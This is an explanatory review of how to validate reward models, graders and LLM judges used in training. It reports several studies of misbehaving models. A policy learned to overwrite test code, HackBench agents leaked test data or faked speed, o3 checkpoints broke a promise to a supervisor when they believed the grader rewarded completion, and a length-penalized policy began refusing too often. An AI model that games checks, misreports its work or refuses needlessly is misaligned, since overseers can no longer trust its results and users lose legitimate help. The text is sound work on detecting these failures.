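With the stronger penalty, the policy gave more wrong answers to factual questions and stated more confidence in its answers. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes and considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them. The policy's tendency to give in to objections, a sign of flattery, showed no statistically significant change.

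The experiment doesn't prove that the reward for length moved to confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training, and they didn't count refusals, which could also have lowered accuracy. The accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the strongest penalty. All the runs used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Even so, the penalty made the policy worse in a way that the obvious checks missed.

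The same team found a related failure with best-of-N sampling when they tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original dependence on length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model. A second method, from Fein and colleagues, did improve results on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models.

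Lamparth and colleagues give four prescriptions for anyone who claims to have removed a bias, and report that none of 30 published works they surveyed provides all the necessary evidence:

1. Optimize a policy against the corrected reward model, with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, and measure the change in true quality.
2. Measure features that the correction didn't target, including at least length, confidence and flattery.
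3. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a change of scale alters the effect of the KL penalty without affecting accuracy.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies of different lineages, and use a form of the correction that doesn't depend on amounts added to every score for the same prompt.

If the correction lowers quality, they also recommend applying only part of it, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction helps, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

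### Running the trial

In this invented example, which combines the checks above, a team plans to train a chat policy with PPO. The team starts with best-of-N because it needs no training. The policy writes 1,024 responses to each of 200 new prompts, and the reward model scores them all. The team then computes the reward variance. If the variance is far below that of other candidate reward models on the same scale, the team tries another one before paying for human ratings.

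The team then draws random groups of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 responses from this pool and keeps the highest-scoring response in each group. For every prompt and every group size N, three people compare this response with a random one from the starting policy, without knowing which is which. This takes 3,000 judgments across the five values of N, which cost at least $3,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label. The team also has people directly compare the responses kept at neighboring values of N, because a decline at large N can be too small to show up in comparisons with the starting policy.

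Best-of-N can only select responses that the starting policy already writes, so the team next does a short PPO run with the planned prompts, settings and KL penalty. They save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 100 steps. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. In that case d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows at a roughly steady rate, so the checkpoints are about evenly spaced in d. People compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the starting policy and the previous checkpoint.

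At each checkpoint, the team also records how the responses have changed:

- For length, it counts tokens and compares responses to the same prompts.
- For confidence, it asks factual questions with known answers and compares the stated probabilities with the share of right answers.
- For flattery, it objects to correct answers and counts how often the policy abandons them. An LLM judge from an unrelated family also marks undeserved praise.
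- To find unexpected changes, it counts refusals, lists and the words whose use has grown most, and reads a sample of responses.

The stopping rule has to exist before the results do. This team decides to keep the last checkpoint before either of two things happens: people prefer the new checkpoint to the previous one on fewer than half of the prompts, or the gap between stated confidence and accuracy has grown by more than 5 points since the start. The trial might then produce these results:

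| Step | Reward model's score | Preferred to the starting policy | Preferred to the previous checkpoint | Length (tokens) | Factual accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 200 | 56% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 59% | 59% | 210 | 56% | 80% |
| 200 | 1.3 | 65% | 56% | 225 | 55% | 82% |
| 300 | 1.8 | 64% | 49% | 260 | 52% | 86% |
| 400 | 2.2 | 57% | 42% | 310 | 47% | 90% |

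The team keeps the checkpoint from step 200 because, at step 300, people no longer prefer the newer responses and the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 24 to 34 points. The reward model's score keeps rising, so it does not reveal the decline. At step 400, people still prefer the current policy to the one the team started with, even though the current policy has been getting worse.

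With 200 prompts, each preference rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a result of 49% alone isn't proof that quality has stopped rising. The rule will also sometimes stop training too early. If people truly preferred a new checkpoint on 55% of prompts, the measured rate would still fall below half by chance about 8% of the time. Since quality changes little near the peak, stopping too early usually loses less quality than training too long.

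The trial supports training only within the range it covered. If the full run takes the reward model's score on the test prompts above 1.3, the team has no evidence that quality will hold up. The team also needs to repeat the trial if it changes the starting policy, the reward model or the KL penalty. Human ratings at a few points in the full run can reveal problems that appear only with longer training.

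If quality peaks too early to be useful, the team can collect human comparisons of the latest checkpoint's responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final quality, or about 1.4 × b × d for four rounds. They did not test the estimate's assumption that a and b stay the same in every round.

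Human ratings can fail too. If raters and the reward model both favor confident answers, the preference rate may rise while accuracy falls, so the trial includes questions with known answers. Averages can also hide a change, for instance if half the responses become much longer and the other half much shorter. A policy can always drift in a feature that nobody measures. In earlier experiments that Lamparth and colleagues describe, policies trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too often, which a token count would not reveal. Measuring length, confidence and flattery would not have revealed the goblins in OpenAI's models either. A team that finds no harmful drift can therefore claim this only for the features it measured.

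## Checking the graders used for reasoning and agent tasks

In mathematics, programming and agent tasks (where a language model runs commands or clicks through websites), an attempt usually succeeds or fails, and the grader has to determine which. The grader can give a false pass, which rewards a wrong attempt, or a false failure, which rejects a correct one. These errors harm training in different ways, but a single accuracy figure combines them.

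### False passes and false failures

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at hard programming problems, and 5% are correct. The grader passes 98% of the correct attempts and 2% of the wrong ones.

| | Attempts | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Wrong | 950 | 19 | 931 |

The grader's verdict is right 98% of the time, yet 19 of the 68 attempts it rewards are wrong, or 28%. If p is the share of attempts that are correct, s the share of correct attempts that pass, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass, then:

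wrong share of rewarded attempts = (1 − p) × f / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

With the same grader, the share of passed attempts that are actually wrong is 2% when half of all attempts are correct and 67% when only 1% are. As in the fake-citation study, accuracy hides this problem, because when 5% of attempts are correct, a grader that failed every attempt would be 95% accurate.

Training then favors whatever passes falsely. Suppose all 19 false passes come from one trick that always earns the reward, such as overwriting the test program. The trick becomes more common because an honest attempt earns the reward only about 5% of the time (49 of 981). A false failure only withholds a reward, which usually does less harm. But if a verifier always rejects correct answers in one form, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2, the policy learns to avoid that form.

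In *Steering RL Training*, the small model Qwen3-4B could earn its reward by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In every run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it ended up doing so 79% of the time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many variations of reinforcement learning with exploitable graders. Its models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. So a policy won't necessarily exploit a loophole. Training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes tries, so the first thing to look for is false passes among the starting policy's own attempts.

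Well-known test sets contain loopholes too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for incorrect code changes that still pass the tests. Such a change existed for 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and for 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training environment. These figures don't measure how often models exploit the loopholes. Across 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified, scores were 14 points higher on the tasks with loopholes than on other tasks that people had rated equally hard. Some of those passes may come from incorrect changes, but tasks with weak tests could also be easier in ways the ratings don't reflect.

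A team can estimate what share of passes are wrong by having people check a random sample of the attempts that passed. In the example above, 200 attempts drawn from the whole set would include only about 14 passes. Checking 100 passes would put the share that are wrong at 28%, plus or minus 9 points. False failures are too rare among the failed attempts to find by sampling, so it is quicker to give the grader solutions known to be correct, written in several different forms.

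A rubric needs two checks. People first compare the LLM judge's verdict on each criterion with their own. They then read responses that met every criterion, because such a response can still be wrong about something the rubric omits.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and a policy can change the number and order of its steps without changing its answer. Many such models average the step scores. Adding m steps to a solution with k steps then changes the total by:

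m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Suppose the steps of a six-step solution average 0.6, and the policy adds three restatements of earlier lines that score 0.9 each. The average rises by 3/9 × 0.3 = 0.1, although the solution is no better. If the restatements score below the original average, they lower it instead.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five public process reward models on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. Llama 3 70B wrote the solutions and inserted a plausible error in the middle of half of them. The researchers then added redundant steps, reordered steps that don't depend on one another, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". None of these changes affects the final answer. In the table, a score counts as raised if it went up by more than 10%.

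| Process reward model | Correlation with correctness | Drop after padding | Drop after reordering | Scores raised by padding | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 48% | 22% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.41 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 12% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 39% | 15% |
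| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.10 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 2% | 1% |

Models have different weak points, so a user has to run each test on the model they plan to use. Padding raised nearly half of Qwen's scores, while reordering did the most damage to Math-Shepherd and Skywork. RLHFlow looks stable only because its scores had little to do with correctness even before the changes. Confident phrases mattered less, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02, though they raised 14% of Qwen's scores.

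Some of the drop in score after reordering may be justified. Three annotators read a sample of 500 changed solutions and found that the reasoning was no longer coherent in 11% of the reordered ones. The team removed the invalid solutions it identified but may have missed others. Shihab and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results show that padding would raise the score with some models, but not that a policy would learn to pad. Correcting the score for length helps against padding, but it can't help against reordering, which leaves the length unchanged.

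### Testing a reward for rule-breaking before training

A researcher can also edit an answer so that it breaks a rule, then check whether the original gets a higher reward. This is like testing with pairs that differ in one feature, except that one version is clearly unacceptable.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, did this for an agent that searches a collection of texts and answers questions with citations. Its reward sums several terms, including answer quality, support from the cited passages and the resources used in searching. The researchers took recorded answers and broke one rule at a time, keeping the question and the final answer the same. They counted a failure whenever the edited version scored at least as high as the original.

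Deleting the agent's searches or citing a passage that doesn't exist never made the reward fail on 593 questions, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%. But swapping a citation for a real passage that the agent had never retrieved made the reward fail in 4.3% of cases. Trying up to eight replacements and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the failure rate to 6.7%.

A stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages brought both figures to zero. A larger bundle, which combined this penalty with several others, still failed in up to 3.4% of cases because penalties can offset each other. If the original answer breaks a second rule and the edit happens to fix that, only the original receives the second penalty. In one case, the edited answer scored 0.39 points below the original under the single stronger penalty, but the bundle's other penalties shifted the comparison by 0.8 points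 in the edited answer's favor. Anyone who adds a term to a reward therefore has to test the whole reward again.

The stronger penalty passed the test, but training with it didn't reduce the violation. Liu, Cui and colleagues trained two policies otherwise identically, one with the stronger penalty and one without, and the policy trained with it cited unretrieved passages no less often. The violation had occurred in only 18 of that policy's 58,368 training attempts, so it had almost no examples to learn from.

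### Judges of computer use and research reports

When an agent does a task that has no answer key or test program, such as booking a trip or editing a video, an LLM judge usually reads the record of what the agent did and decides whether it succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 such judges with human labels on 1,019 runs by agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators labeled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements.

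The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. The table compares it with two open judges. The last two columns apply the formula for false passes, on the assumption that the error rates stay the same when the success rate changes.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Wrong share of accepted runs if 50% succeed | Wrong share if 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
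| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 11% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 18% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 35% | 91% |

Even the best of these judges would be a poor training signal on tasks that the policy rarely completes. On a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time. About 70% of those runs were failures, so always answering "fail" would have been about as accurate.

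Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, which made up about two thirds of all errors. Many failed runs ended with the agent announcing success, and the judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge (6% to 9%).

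Combining judges barely helps, because they tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three gained about one point over the best single judge. Price also limits the use of strong judges. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 for the full set, or 10 cents per run, so a million verdicts during training would cost about $100,000. The team trained an open judge with 35 billion parameters, which reached 85.6% at a small fraction of that price.

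If the labels used to check a judge come from the agent's own account, the check can miss that the judge depends on that account. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, examined a score meant to detect when one of two models refuses a request and the other complies. The score used only the first 50 characters of each response. It ranked the pairs almost perfectly (0.985, where 0.5 is chance) when the labels came from refusal keywords in those same 50 characters, but the figure fell to 0.592 when the labels came from a judge that read the complete responses. One refusal opened with "Here's a thinking process", which contains no keyword. The judge's labels in this example are debatable, but a controlled experiment on factual questions showed a similar gap. For an agent that claims to have saved a file, the label should come from checking whether the file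 exists.

Research reports are harder still to label, because nobody can look up whether a report is good. *DeepResearch RewardBench*, by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), contains 331 comparisons, each between two, three or four reports of similar length on the same question. LLM judges did much better than trained reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, picked the better of two reports 68% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 fell to 60% when choosing the best of three, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 91%.

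Judges that compared two reports directly were about 25 points more accurate than judges that scored each report alone, because the separate scores clustered around 80 and 85 and often tied. Swapping the order of the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points, so users should run every comparison in both orders.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and people then removed the comparisons where they completely disagreed with the result, so these figures don't measure agreement with independent human preferences. This process may have favored Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average. The judges being tested didn't see the rubrics, and in 64% of the 52 errors that Liu, Zhong and colleagues read closely, the judge had relied on features outside the rubric. In one of these, the rubric gave the most weight to explaining why small models learn better by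 imitating a larger model than by reinforcement learning. All three judges preferred a report that concentrated on the evidence for reinforcement learning, and a human reader without the rubric might have agreed with them.

### Using a model as the auditor

Since people can't read every run, a team may want a second model to look for false passes. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe a practical way to do this for tasks that ask an agent to speed up code. Whenever a solution passes the tests, GPT-5 receives the tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a short rubric that separates real improvement from cheating. It gives several independent verdicts, and the majority decides. As with the computer-use judges, voting won't remove errors that the verdicts share.

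Models can detect cheating well when it is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at spotting the unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests added little.

Long research tasks are much harder to audit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta's HackBench, which contains 169 records of AI agents running machine-learning experiments on their own. In one, the agent added the test data to its training data. In another, it returned dummy text during a speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. In 41 records, the agent cheated unprompted.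 For the other 128, a language model inserted a hack into a real record and adjusted the later output to match.

The auditing model has to name the exact commands that belong to a hack. Precision is the share of named commands that do belong to one, recall is the share of hacking commands that the model names, and F1 combines the two into one figure that is high only if both are high. The researchers computed F1 for each record and averaged the results.

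| Auditing model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The best model's F1 of 65 probably understates how well it would do at the easier task of deciding which runs deserve a closer look. But GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for natural hacks, so the benchmark is missing any that it overlooked. Every record also contains a hack, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on clean runs, which could outnumber correct ones in practice. If 2% of runs contained a hack, and an auditor flagged 80% of those and 5% of the clean ones, three quarters of its alarms would be false. A model can therefore shorten the list of runs that people read, but the evidence doesn't support relying on its verdict alone.

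### Repeating the check during training

A grader's false-pass rate depends on the policy as well as the grader. In the example at the start of this section, 2% of wrong attempts used the trick. If half of all wrong attempts used it later in training, the false-pass rate would be 50% with the same grader.

A policy may also learn to act on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty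 and the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found a similar trend for harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preference gained influence during training relative to the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The relative influence of those three changed comparatively little.

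The paper cites earlier evidence that o3 also reasoned more about its graders as this training went on. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that written reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both alignment and capability tests. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period, so more reasoning about the grader doesn't by itself mean more cheating.

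Both studies examine mainly one training run, and the July study depends on beliefs that the researchers implanted. The increase was also weaker on some of the coding tests. Still, a policy that pays little attention to the grader before training may learn to work out what the grader rewards by the end, so the team also needs to label fresh passes from later checkpoints. Reading the policy's reasoning can't replace this labeling. In one test, reasoning about oversight fell from 55% of samples at the late checkpoint to 3% in the released o3, and OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or only stopped writing it down.

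Spot audits can correct false passes while training continues. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied training with GRPO in which a cheap verifier checks every attempt and a stronger one, such as a full set of tests, can check only some of those that pass. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. If k of the K attempts in a group pass, and all other attempts get the same lower reward, each pass has an advantage of:

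√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

If only one of 16 attempts passes, it has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each pass if eight pass. A false pass therefore has the most influence on hard problems, where few attempts pass. The researchers sent the groups with the fewest passes to the stronger verifier first.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B, starting from a checkpoint at which 24% of training attempts were hacks. The budget allowed them to check a third of the passing attempts. Hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same budget rule and penalty, 36% to 52% of attempts were hacks at the end. Random checks also used about twice as many verdicts from the stronger verifier, because the budget shrinks as hacking disappears and hacking persisted in those runs.

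The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. A pass earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and an exposed hack −2.5, which is as far below the failure score as a pass is above it. When the researchers gave exposed hacks the failure score instead, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups. If every pass in a group is a hack, that score makes all the rewards equal, so training on the group does not discourage the hack.

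The method depends on the stronger verifier being reliable. Programming tasks often have such a verifier, but for computer use or research reports, the verifier may have to be a person. Each training step in this experiment had 256 attempts, so if half passed, the budget would allow about 42 checks per step.

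## How far published alignment papers follow these practices

In 2024, Liu, Yi and colleagues criticized alignment researchers for choosing reward models by intuition and experience, without verifying them. They wrote that few studies reported how accurate their reward models were, and they suspected that some impressive results came from unreliable scores. They didn't count the papers that skipped verification, so this part of their criticism rests on their reading of the field. Their evidence comes from testing ten reward models, most of them from earlier work, and training policies with several.

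### Cleaning HH-RLHF

The team wanted a test set with reliable labels, but some pairs in HH-RLHF contain two identical responses, an empty response, or a "chosen" response that is abusive. The team had GPT-4 judge every pair four times without regard to the original label. If GPT-4 picked the same response at least three times, the team kept the pair and labeled that response as the better one. The team removed pairs for which GPT-4 picked each response twice, along with the identical, empty and toxic ones.

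In the training data, this removed 3,604 of 76,256 pairs and reversed the label on 20,938. The cleaning therefore mainly replaced human judgments with GPT-4's. The table shows the effect on the test sets. Its third column gives the score that the original human labels would get on the cleaned set.

| Test set | Pairs removed | Perfect copy of the human labels | GPT-J | Starling-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
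| Harmlessness | 44% | 62% | 45% | 77% |
| Helpfulness, base | 4% | 76% | 66% | 80% |
| Helpfulness, online | 6% | 55% | 59% | 74% |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 6% | 68% | 65% | 79% |
| Mixed | 5% | 72% | 67% | 80% |

On every set, Starling-34B agreed with the cleaned labels more often than the original human labels did. GPT-J, a reward model that Liu and colleagues advise against using as an evaluator, either beat the human labels' agreement with the cleaned labels or came within 10 points of it on every set except harmlessness. Its 45% on harmlessness is weak evidence of how often it agreed with people, because it could have matched anywhere from 8% to 83% of the original labels on the same pairs, depending on which pairs it got wrong.

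GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 71% of the training pairs that remained, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another. Disagreement at that rate doesn't show that the human label was wrong, though GPT-4 may have been right about many of the labels it reversed. The team hired annotators to judge the responses of trained policies, not to check the reversed labels. The prompt printed in the paper always shows GPT-4 the originally chosen response first, so any position bias would have affected how many labels it reversed.

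Starling has a further advantage on this test because its developers trained the reward models on Nectar, a dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4. Its high accuracy therefore shows that a model trained on GPT-4's preferences can predict them.

### Human scores and trained policies

Liu and colleagues also compared reward model scores with human scores. Three postgraduates scored the responses of a PPO-trained policy. The team divided the responses in each test set into five groups and plotted each group's average human score against its average reward model score. Starling-34B's scores tracked the human scores reasonably well, but GPT-J's did not, so the team used Starling-34B as its automatic evaluator from then on.

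Five points are very few for such a decision, since even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. The annotators had scored individual responses, and averaging those scores discards most of the information. A correlation over the individual responses would have been much more precise and shown whether the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

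The paper's strongest evidence comes from human evaluation of trained policies. The team trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against four reward models of about the same size, using identical settings. Annotators compared each policy's responses with the better response from the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the mixed set | Policy wins | Ties | Policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
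| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

More accurate reward models gave better policies, if Starling-7B's policy is ranked above Pythia-6.9B's because it lost less often. Four policies would fall into this order by chance one time in 24 if accuracy and policy quality were unrelated. Larger gaps in accuracy did not always come with larger gaps in win rate. Ziya and Pythia are two points apart in accuracy, but their policies' win rates differ by 22 points. Pythia and Starling are six points apart, and their policies won equally often. Beaver's low accuracy may also come from a faulty set-up. If so, the same fault might explain its weak policy, which would then be little evidence about the reward model itself.

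The average reward during training was no guide to these results, since it was highest for the worst policy and lowest for the best.

The paper's remaining experiments depend more heavily on GPT-4. DPO on the cleaned data raised the policies' scores, but the scores came from Starling-34B. A policy trained on GPT-4's choices would get higher scores from a reward model trained on GPT-4's choices even if people saw no improvement. GPT-4 also judged the policies that the team trained using Starling-34B and the much smaller Pythia-1.4B with PRO, a method that fine-tunes a policy on responses ranked by a reward model.

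The paper's main warning still holds despite these objections. GPT-J and Starling-34B scored 32 points apart on the harmlessness pairs, so they must have ranked the responses differently on at least 32% of them, whichever labels are right. Swapping one model for the other could easily change a paper's result. The human comparisons also suggest that the choice of reward model affects the trained policy. The paper doesn't establish that the cleaned labels are closer to human preferences than the original ones, or that Starling-34B is a reliable substitute for human judges.

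### Thirty attempts to remove a bias

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 alignment papers that try to correct a known bias. None met their standard of evidence, which requires showing that true quality rose in the optimized policy and that no other unwanted feature changed.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose after optimization, but the work didn't report the changes in other unwanted features | 12 |
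| No measurement of true quality after optimization | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the decline appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues reran the methods. One of the two is by Fein, a co-author of the survey. Its method still improved results for four of the five reward models in the new test.

The result of zero out of 30 is less serious than it sounds, because the standard comes from theorems in the same paper and wasn't available when the earlier works were written. Lamparth and colleagues also classified the works themselves. Missing evidence doesn't mean that a method failed, and 12 of the works did measure an improvement. The result in the last row is harder to excuse, because 13 of the 30 works didn't measure quality after optimization, even though Gao and colleagues had shown by 2022 that the score and true quality can diverge during it.

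None of the 30 works measured the optimized policy's confidence, although many biases occur together. Penalizing length, for example, discourages a policy from expressing doubt, because hedging takes words. A length penalty might also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. The evidence is mixed, since an LLM judge classified the responses, and separate yes-or-no verdicts from the same models showed no reliable link with length. Flattery also didn't change significantly in the team's own length penalty experiment.

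### How often researchers check LLM judges

Larger surveys of neighboring fields have counted how many papers use LLM judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 3,334 papers on generating text, mostly dialogue, translation, summarization and question answering. Fewer than 1% of these used an LLM judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. Over the whole period, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

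Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37%) compared it with human judgments. The abstract gives a figure below 8%, but that is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which didn't use an LLM judge. The rate doesn't seem to be improving. In 2025, 16% of all papers made the comparison, which is about 35% of those that used a judge.

These numbers depend on a language model's reading of the papers. Yang and colleagues checked that reading on a sample of 90 papers, and human readers agreed with the model 89% of the time about whether a comparison existed. If the other 11% were all errors in one direction, the true rate could be as low as about 30% or as high as about 45%. The software that converted the papers to text also lost most tables, so the model may have missed some comparisons.

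Comparing an LLM judge with human ratings can also show that the judge is weak. In 70 papers reviewed by hand, LLM judges' scores correlated fairly highly with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower. Validating a judge on overall quality therefore doesn't show that it works for narrower qualities.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Thirteen, or 27%, involved no human experts. The other 36 had a median of three experts, but some of them may not have validated their judge, because their experts' role was to write or annotate reference answers.

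Tests for bias were rarer. Thirty-six studies reported none. Only one tested whether the judge favored long answers, three tested whether the order of the answers mattered, and two tested whether the judge favored its own output. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies and were the only judges in 27. Li, Akhtar and colleagues consider using a GPT judge a risk when the graded model is also a GPT model, because the two may share errors.

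Neither review measures practice in alignment research. Yang and colleagues covered conferences that publish some alignment work, but they left out the main machine learning conferences and tasks such as programming, where a program can check the output. In the medical review, only three of the 49 studies used the judge to train a model, so it barely covers the use in which a judge's errors are most likely to be exploited. The reviews do show that papers often omit human validation even in fields where researchers have long relied on human evaluation. They give no reason to expect alignment papers to do much better, but the actual rate of validation in those papers could be higher or lower.

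### Four recent alignment papers

Individual papers show more clearly what researchers do and don't check. The four below are examples and can't be used to estimate how often researchers make these checks. Janiak and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare methods for training chat models. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained models toward several goals at once, such as explaining mathematics both correctly and engagingly. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a way to make a fine-tuned model describe hidden behavior it acquired in training. The fourth is the length penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

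| Paper | Agreement with people | Test under changed conditions | Origin of the judge or reward model | Final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | 1,920 responses; 98.4% on safety, 84.8% on proactivity | New kinds of prompts, used to test the policies and not the judge | Llama 3.1 70B as judge; a separate reward model trained on instruction and safety data | The judge, which had no role in training |
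| Shen and colleagues | 77% on engagement in mathematics | Random errors added to the reward model's choices | Qwen2.5 as judge for mathematics; reward models trained on a language model's labels for human values | Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and people for engagement; trained reward models for human values |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Kappa of 0.53 with the majority of six raters | Agreement reported separately for seven hidden behaviors | Exact version of GPT-5.4 mini, with the full prompts | The judge, with results corrected by the raters' labels |
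| Lamparth and colleagues | Answer keys take the place of human labels | Trained policies tested on tasks unlike the training prompts | Named public reward model, with training settings | Tests with answer keys |

Janiak and colleagues kept training and evaluation apart, but their judge compared some of the policies' responses with reference answers it had written itself. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the reference answers for two sets of unfamiliar safety prompts, and people then reviewed and corrected them. If it favored its own writing, every policy would look worse on those sets. The study would then overstate how much safety declined on unfamiliar prompts, although the ranking of the training methods might still be right.

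Shen and colleagues' evaluation was more obviously circular, which they acknowledged and tested. In mathematics, a Qwen model labeled the engagement data for training and scored the results. It rated 50% of the original model's solutions as engaging and 87% of the trained model's, a gain of 37 percentage points. When GPT-4o repeated the evaluation, the shares were 84% and 97%, a gain of 13 points.

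Three people also judged solutions to 100 of the problems, and the majority found 64% of the original model's solutions engaging and 87% of the trained model's. The Qwen judge rated 46% and 85% of the same solutions engaging. The gain was therefore 39 points by the judge's ratings and 23 by the human ratings. Shen and colleagues write that GPT-4o's results match the original judge's in direction and scale, but in percentage points only the direction matches. Some of the difference arises because GPT-4o rated the original model's solutions higher, which left less room for improvement. The check supports the claim that training made the explanations more engaging, but not any particular figure for the gain.

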